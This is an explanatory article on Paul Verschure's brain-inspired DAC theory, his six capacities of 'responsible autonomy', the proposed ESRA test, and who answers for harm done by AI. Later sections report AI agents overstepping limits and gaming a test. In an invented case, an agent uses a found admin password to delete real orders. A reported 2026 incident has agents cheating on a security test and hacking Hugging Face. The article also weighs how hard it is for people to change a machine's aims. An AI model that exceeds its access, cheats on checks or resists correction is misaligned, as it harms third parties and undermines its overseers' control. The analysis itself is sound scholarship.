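# Paul Verschure on the ethical and social risks of brain-inspired AI

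## Who is Paul Verschure, and what does he mean by a brain-based machine?

Paul Verschure is a Dutch neuroscientist who has spent more than three decades building machines based on a theory of how the brain works. He is a distinguished professor of psychobiology at the Miguel Hernández University of Elche, in Spain. In November 2026 he published two papers on free will in people and machines. He argues that no current AI system governs its own conduct, and that blaming such a system lets the people behind it escape responsibility. Both claims rely on his theory, Distributed Adaptive Control (DAC), which treats mind and brain as a layered system for controlling action. Machines built on DAC are examples of brain-inspired AI, which here means AI designed from a theory of how brains work, a definition that excludes many systems called "neural networks".

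Verschure trained as a psychologist. From January 2006 to December 2021 he held a research professorship at ICREA, a Catalan institution for senior scientists, and ICREA's *Verschure, Paul FMJ* credits him and his team with over 400 articles. An older profile, ICREA's *Paul Verschure*, also lists him as founder and chief executive of Eodyne Systems and as a consultant to the European Commission. His models of perception and learning have run on wheeled and flying robots, avatars and interactive rooms, according to the biography for his Oxford talk *The Soul of the Machine*. The same biography describes virtual-reality systems for people recovering from stroke and other brain damage. Technologies based on DAC have treated thousands of stroke patients, according to RUVID's *Un nuevo método permite medir el libre albedrío de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), a press release from a network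 of Valencian universities. The release gives no results for these patients. Verschure sees an injured brain as a control system that has lost a function, so to treat it he needs a theory of what each function does.

### Why build the thing at all?

The opening chapter of *DAC Distributed Adaptive Control*, a textbook on the theory edited by Verschure and Duff, explains why the robots are built. In it, Verschure and his co-author Tony Prescott, a cognitive neuroscientist at Sheffield, complain that brain science is collecting measurements faster than explanations. They take their remedy from the eighteenth-century philosopher Giambattista Vico, who held that we understand only what we make. A machine built according to a good theory of the brain should behave as the theory predicts.

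Verschure's definition of a brain-based machine is stricter than the term suggests. In *The Distributed Adaptive Control Theory of the Mind and Brain* (2017), he rejects "biological inspiration" as a method, so "brain-inspired AI" is an awkward label for his work. He argues that it is not enough to borrow an idea from biology and then build whatever works. The design must be constrained by anatomy, physiology and behaviour together, and the machine must act in real time in the real world, using energy and computation comparable to an animal's. A machine that merely passes for a person, as in Alan Turing's test, meets none of these requirements.

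In Verschure's account, the brain controls the integrity of the body. Living things fall apart unless they keep acting to prevent it, and the brain's job is to choose those actions. Computation may be a fair description of how it does so, but he treats that description as secondary.

### The four layers

The theory's standard exercise is a foraging task, such as one in which a small wheeled robot must find a charging point in an arena before its battery runs out. In the textbook, students work through one of these tasks a layer at a time.

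The lowest layer, the somatic layer, is the robot's body, including its sensors, wheels and battery. It determines what the robot can detect, what it can do and what it needs. Verschure treats the body as part of the controller, whereas engineers usually separate a controller from the thing it controls.

The reactive layer adds reflexes, which the designer builds in. The robot backs off when it hits a wall and moves forward when it senses the charger close by. Each reflex serves a need, and needs can clash, as when the charger stands against the wall. A regulator therefore shifts the balance among the reflexes to suit the state of the whole body, a process called allostatic control. When the battery is nearly flat, for example, the regulator can give approach more weight than avoidance. Robots that run on reflexes are an old idea, but Verschure adds a second use for the reflex. When one fires,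 it also marks the moment as important for the layers above, which learn from it.

*Embodied Artificial Intelligence through Distributed Adaptive Control* (Moulin-Frier, Sanchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2017), which Verschure co-wrote, explains what this means for machine learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and reward, the reward is a single number attached to some state of the outside world. In a DAC machine, the reward comes from changes in several internal quantities, such as energy and safety.

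With reflexes alone, the robot would hit the wall every time. The adaptive layer lets it learn as Pavlov's dogs did. The robot regularly sees the wall before the bump, and after enough bumps the sight alone makes it turn. The more unexpected an event is, the more the robot learns from it, a principle that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner formulated in 1972. Once the robot predicts the bump well, it learns little more from it.

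Verschure thinks this also solves the "symbol grounding" problem, which is how anything inside a machine comes to mean something. For this robot, a wall is the kind of sight that comes before a certain kind of bump, and no programmer had to supply that definition. This seems right for walls and chargers. It is much less obvious how a robot could learn the meaning of "promise" or "owner" this way, since there is no physical contact to learn from, and those are the words that matter in discussions of responsibility.

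The contextual layer supplies memory and plans. As the robot drives around, its short-term memory stores pairs of what it expected to perceive and what it did. It stores a pair only when the adaptive layer's recent predictions have been accurate, which helps keep unreliable expectations out of memory. When the robot reaches the charger or fails, the whole sequence passes in order into long-term memory, labelled with the outcome. Later, when no reflex or learned reaction is strong enough to take over, the robot compares what it now perceives with these stored sequences. It selects a remembered step using four factors: the current goal, the match with present perception, the value of the outcome minus the effort of reaching it, and whether the step follows the one just taken, which lets the robot link individual memories into a route.

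Verschure and a colleague, P. Althaus, put this choice into mathematical form in 2003. For each action *a*, the robot's expected gain is

⟨g⟩ₐ = Σₙ p(sₙ | r) · G(a, sₙ)

where *r* is what the adaptive layer currently perceives, each *sₙ* is a state the world might be in according to memory, *p* is the probability of that state given the perception, and *G* is the gain from taking the action if the state is the true one. Suppose a red patch on the floor makes it 70 per cent likely that the robot is at one junction and 30 per cent that it is at another. Turning left gains 1 at the first junction and nothing at the second; turning right gains nothing at the first and 2 at the second. Left scores 0.7, right scores 0.6, and the robot goes left. Verschure and Althaus showed that the contextual layer picks the action with the highest score, which makes it optimal in the sense of Bayesian statistics.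 The optimum is relative to what the robot has already learned, of course. A robot with a poor memory of the arena makes the best of a bad map.

Robot experiments that Verschure published with two other colleagues, also in 2003, showed that the top two layers stabilise each other through the robot's behaviour in the world. A robot that follows remembered routes sees less of the arena, and what it does see is more predictable. The adaptive layer's predictions therefore improve, which in turn supports the plans. This effect illustrates why Verschure does not treat a mind as something that can be studied apart from its body and surroundings.

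### Other agents, and what consciousness might be for

Verschure describes the controller's task as a set of questions. To work out *how* to act, the robot has to determine *why* (the battery is low), *what* (the charger), *where* (the far corner) and *when* (after the red patch, and before the power runs out). He calls this the H4W problem. A second robot competing for the same charger adds another question, *who*, and turns the problem into H5W, the problem of acting among other agents. The new question is harder than the rest because the robot can't observe a rival's aims, and two rivals that look exactly alike can be about to do different things.

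To tackle H5W, Verschure's group moved the architecture into humanoid robots that interacted with a person face to face. They added drives to socialise and to ask for knowledge, the ability to model the other person, some language learning, and an autobiographical memory that organises the robot's experiences by the H5W questions. Verschure candidly limits his claim of success to "restricted task domains with a single human". This result is modest compared with the ambition, since dealing with one cooperative person in a laboratory is much simpler than dealing with a society.

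Verschure also links the *who* question to the function of consciousness. In a podcast interview with Prescott and Tim Pearce, *Paul Verschure on consciousness and distributed adaptive control*, he proposes that consciousness evolved for survival in a world full of other minds. An agent in such a world has to run many simulations at once of what the others may do. After a good or bad outcome, it needs to know which simulations to trust more next time and which to trust less, which engineers call a credit assignment problem. Verschure suggests that the single, unified scene of conscious experience solves this problem. This can be read as saying that the agent uses a common record of what happened to correct its many guesses. *The Morphospace of Consciousness* (2023), a joint paper, presents a related idea using game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It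 proposes that the mechanisms of consciousness arose as a strategy for dealing with other players.

The rival view, epiphenomenalism, is that brain activity produces consciousness but consciousness does nothing in return, so a creature without it could behave just as we do. If Verschure is right, such a creature should do worse, specifically when dealing with others. But even if a robot with a unified scene outperformed one without, that wouldn't settle the matter. An epiphenomenalist could credit the information processing and say that the felt experience merely accompanied it.

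This ambiguity affects one of his predictions. Verschure expects that a robot able to take on any task will need "a form of robot consciousness". He does not say there whether this form would include felt experience or only the function he thinks experience performs.

### How this differs from a language model

A large language model, by contrast, learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and further training then shapes its answers. It has no battery to keep charged and no collisions to avoid. Verschure drew his own contrast in 2017, before today's language models, with image classifiers and programs that played Atari games and Go. He objected that they needed vast data and computing power, relied on people to label the data, and left people to specify knowledge and procedures in advance. Some of this is now out of date, since language models learn mostly from text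 that nobody has labelled, though people did write it. His objection about the body still applies, because a language model has no needs of its own from which its aims could grow.

Moulin-Frier and colleagues stress that DAC leaves open how each module is built, so the difference does not lie in the components. They also classify well-known AI systems by the DAC layers they cover. DeepMind's Atari player, a deep neural network, covers all of the adaptive layer. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, also covers the adaptive layer and adds planning from the contextual layer. By the same reasoning, a language model that makes plans and keeps notes would cover much of the contextual layer but leave the bottom two layers empty.

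Verschure is interested in whose aims a machine serves. The bottom layers matter here because, in his theory, they are where a reason to act comes from. If a machine lacks them, somebody else has to provide that reason, though their absence may matter very little for what the machine can get done. RUVID describes the resulting question as whether an AI system acts as an autonomous agent or remains a tool whose goals and rules come from outside.

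### The 2019 talk

He had reached that question some years before the recent papers. In the abstract of his 2019 conference talk, *The self in action*, subtitled "Volition in men, mice and machines", he writes that moral responsibility depends on free will, which hardly anyone understands and some think is an illusion. Yet the common worry about future AI "assumes artificial volition", that is, machines with a will of their own.

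His answer was DACv, an extension of DAC in which volition draws on four systems: executive control (roughly, holding to a goal and suppressing distractions), agency, the self, and "mind-travel", which seems to mean placing oneself mentally in another time or situation. In the abstract, he promised preliminary data from epilepsy patients with electrodes inside the skull, as well as a version of DACv running in an embodied AI system. The abstract contains no results, so it is evidence only of what he was thinking in 2019. One may also doubt the premise, because although some worries about AI assume a machine with a will, a machine without one can do a great deal of harm by carrying out a badly chosen instruction.

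### The public record

The papers Verschure wrote alone carry the most weight. They are the 2017 account of DAC, a 2016 journal article on consciousness that he gives as the reference for his 2019 talk, and two 2026 papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. The 2026 papers set out six capacities for "responsible autonomy", a five-level successor to DAC called DACva, and a proposed set of tests called ESRA. RUVID's press release on them is dated 27 November 2026, and Spanish press coverage such as EcoAvant's *Libre albedrío medible* (2026) followed on 1 December.

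Outsiders can't tell which sentences in the joint papers are Verschure's. The references in *The Morphospace of Consciousness* also list a 2019 conference paper on "latent morality" in algorithms and a 2020 one on machine morality. Verschure is the last of four authors on both.

The Convergent Science Network, which began as an EU-funded training programme in biologically based technology, also has a 120-episode podcast series, *How collaboration arrises and why it fails* (the spelling is the network's). Verschure is sometimes the guest, but often he is the interviewer. In *Aaron Schurger on free will and readiness potential*, for example, the case against a famous experiment on free will is Schurger's and shouldn't be quoted as Verschure's.

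There is little on record from Verschure about AI and employment. In an undated notice, ICREA announced an article he wrote for the Barcelona newspaper *La Vanguardia* on the future of intelligent machines. He also appeared in an episode called "¿Seguiremos trabajando?" ("Will we go on working?"), but the notice from IBEC, the Barcelona bioengineering institute where he then worked, gives the title and not his answer.

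## How does he propose to tell an autonomous machine from a tool?

Verschure proposes a list of six capacities and a way to test whether a system has them. The list comes from *The six capacities of responsible autonomy*, one of the two papers he published on 10 November 2026. Its subtitle, as EcoAvant gives it, refers to naturalising free will "in biological and artificial systems", which means explaining it as a natural process, without appeal to a soul or to gaps in the laws of physics. Verschure regards free will as something a brain achieves by controlling its own activity. On this view, people can have more or less of it, injury can reduce it, and a machine could in principle have it too.

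His name for the six capacities together is responsible autonomy. To the extent that an agent has them, it governs its own conduct.

### The lost wallet

Verschure explains the capacities by imagining a person who finds a wallet while hurrying to work. Both RUVID and EcoAvant retell the example.

*Active decoupling* is the ability to think beyond what is in front of you. Someone who finds a wallet on the pavement, for example, can imagine its owner elsewhere discovering the loss. This ability can fail after frontal-lobe damage, and some patients pick up and use any object within reach for no reason.

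*Endogenous drive* means that the agent's own needs, motives and goals, as well as its surroundings, shape what it does. For example, the finder wonders whether returning the wallet will make her late. *Leeway* is the ability to come up with several courses of action, including new ones. She could look for the owner, take the wallet to the police or post a notice.

*Normative self-governance* involves working out what other people expect and refraining from conduct that would break social norms, such as keeping the contents of a wallet one has found. Knowing the norm is not enough, since people with some forms of dementia can state a rule correctly and break it soon afterwards.

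*Diachronic integrity* ties the present decision to commitments and values the person has held over time. Someone who has always been honest is unlikely to keep the money. *Experiential ownership* is the experience of one's thoughts, decisions and actions as one's own, so that the finder recognises herself as the person deciding. This too can fail by itself, as when some people with schizophrenia report that a thought in their head belongs to somebody else.

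When asked about the wallet, a current language model will describe the owner's distress, list the options, state the norm and explain in the first person why it would hand the wallet in. This answer is weak evidence that the model is autonomous, because it could have learned the answer from the many things people have written about honesty and lost property. Verschure therefore needs to explain what must happen inside an agent for it to be autonomous.

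### Generating, comparing, committing

His account, DACva, extends DAC to volition (willing an action) and agency (being its source), with five levels of control. The lowest regulates the body, while the upper end represents other people and the self. The textbook's foraging robot could manage without that upper end because it didn't need to work out what anyone else wanted. According to InternetUA's *Хто винен у помилках ШІ* (2026), Verschure thinks the need to work out what others want drove the evolution of the capacities.

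DACva centres on a cycle that Verschure calls the CESP cascade. Starting from a concrete situation, the system constructs possible courses of action, compares them and selects one. It then checks whether its confidence and commitment are high enough to go ahead. If they aren't, it generates new alternatives. Once it acts, the result becomes part of its experience. According to RUVID, the six capacities are involved at different points in this cycle.

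DACva adds a check before acting to the older DAC model. The DAC robot at the junction scored a left turn at 0.7 and a right turn at 0.6, so it went left. A DACva agent could judge 0.7 too low and look for another route. Similarly, the finder might prefer leaving the wallet on a wall to pocketing it, feel uneasy about both, and then think of asking in the café next door. This cycle also needs a way to stop, because she has limited time to decide.

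However, the cycle alone can't distinguish an agent from a tool. A programmer can build a very similar cycle around a language model by having it propose several plans, score them, and try again if every score is low. The difference would have to lie in where the scores come from and what holds the system to a commitment.

RUVID reports that DACva expresses its functions mathematically, relates them to possible brain mechanisms and comes with experiments that could refute it. InternetUA adds that researchers have tested the underlying theory, DAC, in more than 370 studies, including work on stroke rehabilitation. That record is substantial, but it supports the new claims only indirectly, because a patient's recovery of arm movement reveals much less about how people keep promises than about how the brain controls movement.

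### Intervening inside the system

Verschure proposes the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy (ESRA), in which testers intervene in a system's internal processes. InternetUA reports that they would check whether the system can find alternatives by itself, keep commitments, take account of social norms and distinguish its own goals from outside instructions. He offers ESRA as an alternative to the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge in Turing's test sees only the messages, so a machine can pass by any method that produces convincing ones.

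In an invented example, an AI agent writes that it has promised to return a wallet, and then returns it. The promise may have caused the return, or an instruction to be helpful may have caused both, in which case the promise made no difference. An observer can't tell which by watching, but a tester could weaken the agent's internal record of the promise and leave the instruction alone. If the agent then stopped trying to return the wallet, the promise had helped cause its behavior. The tester could also remove the instruction and see whether the agent still pursued any goal.

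Neuroscientists have long reasoned this way about brain damage, and they know it can mislead them. An injury that leaves a patient unable to speak also stops her from making spoken promises, but that doesn't show that the damaged area stores promises. An ESRA tester would likewise have to show that an intervention had changed the intended process and little else. This is easier in a DAC robot, whose designers know which module holds which memory. In a large language model, the tester would first have to find the promise among billions of unlabelled numerical settings. If the developer hasn't published those settings, the tester would also need its permission.

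Verschure also means ESRA to apply to biological systems, but it would be unethical to disable a volunteer's conscience to observe the effect. Evidence about people would therefore have to come mostly from patients, brain stimulation and behaviour, so a person's score and a machine's score would rest on rather different evidence even if both used the same scale.

### The two incidents of 2026

Verschure concludes that no present AI system has responsible autonomy. InternetUA reports this conclusion alongside an analysis of two AI security incidents from 2026. It says the systems involved failed at least three of the six criteria, because their goals and rules of conduct came from outside and people could change or cancel them.

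InternetUA doesn't identify the incidents or list the missing capacities. More than one incident that year could fit. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) discusses one involving OpenAI and the AI model host Hugging Face, as well as patterns across the industry. Painter is president of METR, which evaluates AI systems. There is no evidence that Verschure analysed the same incident.

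His reasons suggest which capacities were missing. A system whose goals come from outside seems to lack endogenous drive, and one whose rules come from outside seems to lack normative self-governance. If people can cancel a system's aims at will, its diachronic integrity is also in doubt. This is inferred from his reported reasons, and the published scoring may differ.

The analysis also seems to fall short of the test that Verschure proposes. An analyst can learn from an incident record who gave the instructions and who could stop the system, but these facts concern the organisation around the machine, and ESRA is supposed to examine mechanisms inside it. RUVID calls ESRA a proposal, and neither RUVID nor InternetUA reports anyone running the full suite on a current model. The claim that no present system qualifies therefore appears to rest mainly on an argument about where such systems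 get their goals.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion using different criteria. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) distinguish basic, autonomous and moral agency. They argue that current AI lacks genuine agency and autonomy, partly because it operates within "rigid boundaries of pre-programmed objectives". The word "rigid" is hard to reconcile with the events of 2026, when Painter testified at a Senate hearing entitled "Rogue AI". But an agent can cross a boundary without having a goal of its own, for example by breaking into a server to finish a task that somebody else assigned.

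### Whose goals are they?

Saying that a machine's goals come "from outside" could mean that someone else put them there or that someone else can change them now. Verschure's test looks very different depending on which he means.

Hakli and Mäkelä argue in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* that a robot's history as a product of engineering would undermine its autonomy, even if it had every capacity that moral agency usually requires. They rely on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who thinks that an agent's autonomy depends partly on how it came to have its values. In one of Mele's examples, Ann is a philosopher devoted to her work, and Beth is an equally gifted colleague with other interests. Their dean secretly has Beth brainwashed into sharing Ann's values. Beth now has the same values and abilities as Ann, yet she seems to have lost some authority over her own life. Hakli and Mäkelä argue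 that a robot could be in a similar position.

If they are right, no set of present capacities is enough to make a machine autonomous, and a tester could examine every mechanism in it without finding the problem. Verschure can hardly accept this, since he proposes that an agent may have responsible autonomy whether or not it is human. His own robots would also fail a test of origin, because their designers gave them their reflexes and their need to recharge.

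He could reply that nobody chooses their starting values. The finder of the wallet got her hunger from evolution and perhaps her honesty from her parents. On this view, what matters is whether she can now control how she acts on them. This reply favours the reading in terms of control. That reading also suits ESRA better, because a tester can investigate how a system's goals respond to interference.

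A machine would then score higher the harder it was for people to change its aims, so a developer who wants to be able to correct a faulty system has good reason to build one that scores low on this part of ESRA. Because a high score could be alarming, it would be unwise for engineers to treat the suite as a target. The conflict may not be total. A person of integrity changes her mind when someone gives her a good reason, and a machine might similarly respond to reasons while resisting arbitrary interference. Its owners would still have to worry about cases where their reasons did not change its aims.

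### Do the criteria presuppose his theory?

Verschure had the theory before he listed the six capacities. In 2019 he introduced his account of volition as "starting from" DAC. RUVID reports that he drew the later list from philosophy, neuroscience and other disciplines, which partly answers the charge of circularity. But ESRA was developed from DACva, and anyone testing for mechanisms must already have some idea which ones to look for. A machine that governed itself in an unfamiliar way might fail because it didn't divide up the work as DACva does.

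This worry is most serious for endogenous drive. DAC traces an agent's aims to the needs of its body. If ESRA does the same, a language model fails this criterion before testing begins. If other internally generated goals can count, the tester needs a way to recognise them that doesn't depend on bodily needs such as food, safety or battery charge.

Keith Farnsworth, a biologist at Queen's University Belfast, reached a similar list by starting from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, in *Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (2017). He requires an agent to have a self, more than one option it could actually carry out, and an internal means of choosing that isn't merely random. The agent must use an internal model to predict the results of its options, and judge them by a goal it generates itself. These requirements are close to active decoupling, leeway and endogenous drive.

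Farnsworth differs from Verschure on what else is needed. He requires an agent to be a self-maintaining whole, like a living organism, and sees the lack of this as the main obstacle for present-day robots. He does not think consciousness is necessary. Fairly simple organisms that can learn might therefore have free will on his account, though they would presumably do very badly on Verschure's criterion of normative self-governance.

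In *Neurocognitive free will*, Hills (2019) adds access to unpredictability, which Verschure's six capacities don't include. This addresses an old dilemma. If an agent's history fixes what it does, it seems unable to do otherwise, but if chance fixes it, the choice hardly seems the agent's own. Hills's solution is for the agent to deliberate by searching its own mental representations, adjusting the amount of unpredictability to serve its goals. Chance helps produce options, and the agent's goals guide the choice among them. This could explain how Verschure's agent comes up with alternatives it has never considered. Language models also have adjustable randomness, but a developer or user commonly sets it, whereas Hills wants the agent to adjust it. Hills also gives the conscious construction of the self a role in generating and choosing alternatives, which puts him closer to Verschure than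 to Farnsworth.

The overlap suggests that options, internal models and goals aren't just products of DAC. The emphasis on norms and lasting commitments is more distinctive, perhaps because of the word "responsible". Verschure wants to identify agents that can answer for what they do, and a creature could choose freely without understanding what it owes anyone, so he has reason to ask for more than Farnsworth does.

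### Measuring ownership, and drawing a line

Experiential ownership is the hardest of the six to test. In a functional sense, a system has it if it tracks which events it caused, for example by comparing the result it predicted with what happened. A robot can do that, and a tester can check whether it does. In a felt sense, the system must also have a subjective experience of acting.

Volunteers who press a key and hear a tone shortly afterwards tend to judge the interval as shorter than it was. The effect disappears when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the finger move instead. Many psychologists treat the effect as an indirect measure of whether people sense an action as their own, though others dispute this interpretation. The measure is informative partly because we already assume that the volunteers are conscious. The same effect in a machine wouldn't show that it senses its actions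 as its own. If the machine had learned to talk from human writing, its claim to do so wouldn't settle the question either.

Experts disagree about whether a digital machine could have the felt kind. In *Could AI become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Mitchell (2026) examines an argument by Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi that consciousness, in the sense of felt experience, is "extraordinarily unlikely" in digital, silicon-based systems. Mitchell agrees that we have no good reason to think current AI is conscious, but thinks their argument about the future goes too far. If ownership requires felt experience and Seth and his colleagues are right, such machines will almost certainly fail this criterion, however well they do on the other five. If the functional kind is enough, some existing robots may already meet it to a small degree. RUVID describes ownership as experiencing thoughts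 and decisions as one's own, which suggests the felt kind, but also explains it as recognising oneself as the one who decides, which would fit either.

How much this matters depends on how the six scores combine. EcoAvant quotes Verschure as saying that freedom "is not a property that a system has or lacks". Yet his claim that no present system has responsible autonomy needs a cut-off, as does the finding that two systems failed at least three criteria. A machine that scored 0.9 on five capacities and 0.1 on ownership would average about 0.77, higher than a person who scored 0.7 on all six. If the weakest capacity sets the limit, the person would score higher, by 0.7 to 0.1. RUVID reports that the six *jointly* distinguish an autonomous action from a reflex, which suggests that a high score on one can't fully make up for the absence of another.

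Doctors diagnose high blood pressure with a cut-off on a graded scale, which they justify by studying what happens to patients with different readings. Verschure would need comparable data for autonomy, including scores for healthy adults, children and people with known brain injuries, to show where the control of conduct begins to break down.

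## Who should answer for the harm an autonomous machine does?

Courts decide whether people had enough control over their conduct to answer for it, but Verschure thinks science has left them without a theory of what they are judging. Much of current neuroscience and philosophy treats free will as an illusion, while law and ethics treat people as responsible agents. He calls this mismatch the agency gap. In a remark that RUVID quotes, he says lawmakers are trying to regulate "a ghost in the machines and an illusion in human beings", and that neither side knows how to define an agent. The ghost is the will people imagine in a machine, and the illusion is the will many scientists say people lack. If both descriptions were right, nobody could deserve blame for an accident involving an AI system.

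The gap is probably narrower than he makes it sound. Judges ask whether the defendant knew what she was doing and could have stopped herself, and rarely whether free will exists. They excuse young children, sleepwalkers and some people with severe mental illness. Many philosophers think responsibility needs no more freedom than this, and that a brain can have that freedom while obeying the laws of physics. Verschure's six capacities seem to be a more detailed version of what judges already look for in people. His complaint has more force for machines, because judges have no such established practice for them.

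### From control to blame

InternetUA gives the fullest account of the argument he builds on this. Set out in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent is responsible for its conduct only if it can control that conduct.
2. People outside today's AI systems set the systems' goals and rules, and can change or revoke them.
3. Blaming such a system therefore shields the people who set its goals and rules.
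4. An inquiry into the harm must therefore ask who set them, as well as what the system did.

Having its goals set from outside is not enough to show that a machine lacks control. A hospital sets a nurse's goals and rules and can change them tomorrow, yet she controls what she does on the ward because she can judge an instruction by her own standards and refuse it. Language models also refuse some requests, but their developers trained them to do so and could train them to stop. Verschure must therefore mean that people can replace all of the system's goals and rules, including those it would use to judge an order. That is a strong claim about today's models, since developers don't always succeed in changing how a model behaves.

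Blaming the machine also doesn't logically excuse anyone else, since two burglars can both be guilty of the same burglary. Verschure warns that blaming the machine *may* let developers and organisations escape blame, which is a prediction about how companies, courts and the public behave. There is some evidence for it. Stanger and Schneier (2026), in *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not*, describe how Elon Musk's company xAI responded after its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. The company blamed a change to code outside the model and issued its apology in Grok's name, which demanded very little of the company.

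### Soldiers and officers

InternetUA reports that Verschure compares the problem to the legal distinction between the person who carries out an act and the whole chain of command. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a soldier who commits a war crime usually can't escape liability by saying he obeyed orders. The officer who gave the order is also liable. A commander who gave no order can still be liable for crimes by troops under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them.

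The comparison supports Verschure's demand that investigators look beyond the person or machine that performed the act. But a soldier keeps some of the guilt because he can refuse an unlawful order. If a present-day machine can't refuse on its own account, then, like a rifle, it bears none of the guilt.

But an autonomous machine, unlike a rifle, finds its own way to a target, so the rule on commanders who fail to control their troops seems a better model for AI than the rule on orders. It would apply to a company that released software despite knowing that it tended to exceed its instructions. Lawmakers would have to write a version for machines, however, because the existing rule requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and crimes normally require a guilty mind, which Verschure's machine lacks.

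Verschure thinks the question of who really controls an action is important for regulating both civil and military systems. InternetUA reports no view from him on whether states should ban autonomous weapons or how closely a person should supervise a strike.

### An invented case

Suppose a furniture retailer buys an AI agent from a software vendor, which built it on a large developer's model. On Friday evening the retailer's operations manager tells the agent to make the retailer's order records match those of a delivery firm by Monday. The vendor has set the agent to keep trying when a step fails. When the delivery firm's system rejects its requests, the agent finds an old administrator password in a shared document, logs in and deletes 4,000 real orders that it mistakes for duplicates. The delivery firm loses two days' work. The agent writes in its log, "I decided to remove the duplicates.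 I am sorry for the error."

On Verschure's argument, the log does not establish that the agent is to blame. The agent picked the steps, but the manager supplied the aim, the vendor supplied the rule about persistence, and the developer's training made the agent treat a rejected request as an obstacle to get round. The retailer could have cancelled the job at any time, although nobody was watching at three on Saturday morning. If the retailer announces that "the AI went rogue", the delivery firm may never ask about the persistence setting. An inquiry based on Verschure's argument would start with that setting, and would also examine why the retailer allowed the agent to use passwords it happened to find.

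### Does a court need a theory of agency?

The delivery firm's lawyer might find this discussion unnecessary, because product liability usually depends on whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the harm, not on what the product intended. When a faulty kettle burns down a kitchen, the manufacturer pays for the damage. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished having the capacities that make a person answerable from being liable to pay or be punished. Verschure's opening premise is plausible for blame, but someone can owe compensation without having controlled the conduct that caused the harm, as employers do when an employee injures a customer at work.

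Recent lawsuits give this objection more weight. A fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with Character.AI's chatbot, and his mother sued the company. As Stanger and Schneier recount, the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, and that product liability law didn't apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway accepted neither argument. In a separate suit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide, OpenAI also invoked free speech, and argued that it offers ChatGPT "as is" and that the boy had bypassed its safeguards. None of these defences relied on the chatbot being an agent, so a better theory of agency would not have answered them.

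Verschure's work could matter if a company instead argued that its machine had acted freely. Judges often hold that a free and deliberate act by another person breaks the chain of causation. If a shop sells a kitchen knife and the buyer stabs someone, the shop hasn't legally caused the stabbing. The vendor in the invented case might argue that its agent freely chose to use the password, and that this choice broke the chain between the vendor's settings and the damage. A judge would then need to know what makes a choice free. Evidence that the agent lacked several of the six capacities would be a good reason to reject the defence.

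### Behaviour that nobody chose

Nobody told the agent to delete orders. The retailer, the vendor and the developer could each say that they set a goal or a rule and didn't foresee that the agent would follow it this way. New York City's MyCity chatbot raised the same difficulty. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) reports that it told business owners they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written code for those answers. Farrar adds that OpenAI's agents surprised their creators in July 2026 when they set out to cheat on a security test, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face.

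Such cases challenge the idea that a system's goals come from outside. OpenAI presumably set the test, but the agents themselves came up with the subgoal of breaking into another company. Verschure can reply that a subgoal derives from the original goal, and that people answer for foreseeable *kinds* of harm even when the details surprise them. A firm that gives an agent broad access and tells it to persist should expect it to eventually go where it isn't wanted. Each incident that becomes public strengthens this reply by making such harm easier to foresee.

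According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026), Verschure attributes two AI security incidents to failures of design and development, not to any independent will. But a design can fail even when its designers took every precaution known at the time. Lawmakers must then either leave the loss with the victim or make someone pay who was not at fault.

Farrar describes the "canine agentic framework", a proposal from Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard. They borrow from medieval English law on animals and sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be made to answer for them. A low-risk system with a clear owner, such as the New York chatbot, is a Pomeranian, and its owner must correct its mistakes and compensate the people they harm. A riskier system under human control, such as one that ranks emergency patients, is a pit bull and needs closer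 regulation. An open model that thousands of developers have copied and altered is a fox. A dangerous system that nobody controls is a wolf.

The analogy exposes a limit in Verschure's argument. A dog has needs and aims of its own, so it would do better than a language model on at least one of his six capacities, yet its owner is still liable when it bites. Some autonomy therefore need not shift liability away from people. Foxes and wolves pose a more practical problem for him. Weinstock describes a person giving a task to one agent, which divides it among thousands of others, until no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. Investigators trying to establish who set the goals might find a great many people, or no one.

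### The nearest employee

Companies can avoid that outcome simply by naming one person as the owner of each agent. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) warns that this can move the blame from the machine to an employee who did not design it, can't fully inspect it and had little power to stop it. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology and its makers.

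Something like this happened after a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer was driving. SmarterArticles also cites an interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend decisions made by AI systems. The study is too small to show how common the problem is, but it suggests that the problem extends well beyond cars.

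The operations manager in the invented case is an obvious candidate for the crumple zone, because she typed the instruction and investigators who asked only who set the goal would look no further. Verschure's question about rules extends the inquiry to the vendor. His point about revocation is more helpful. He uses the fact that people can change or cancel a system's goals to show that the machine lacks control, and the same fact can show which people have it. The manager's share of the blame should reflect that she could have cancelled the job but could not change the persistence setting or the model's training, and may not have known about either.

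### Could the machine ever take a share?

Frank Martela of Aalto University in Finland examined two agents based on language models: Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, and a fictional killer drone with the cognitive abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. According to Aalto University, he concluded that both seem to have free will in a functional sense, which requires goals, genuine alternatives and control over one's actions. Neuroscience News infers that moral accountability may shift from developers to the AI agents themselves, which is the outcome Verschure fears.

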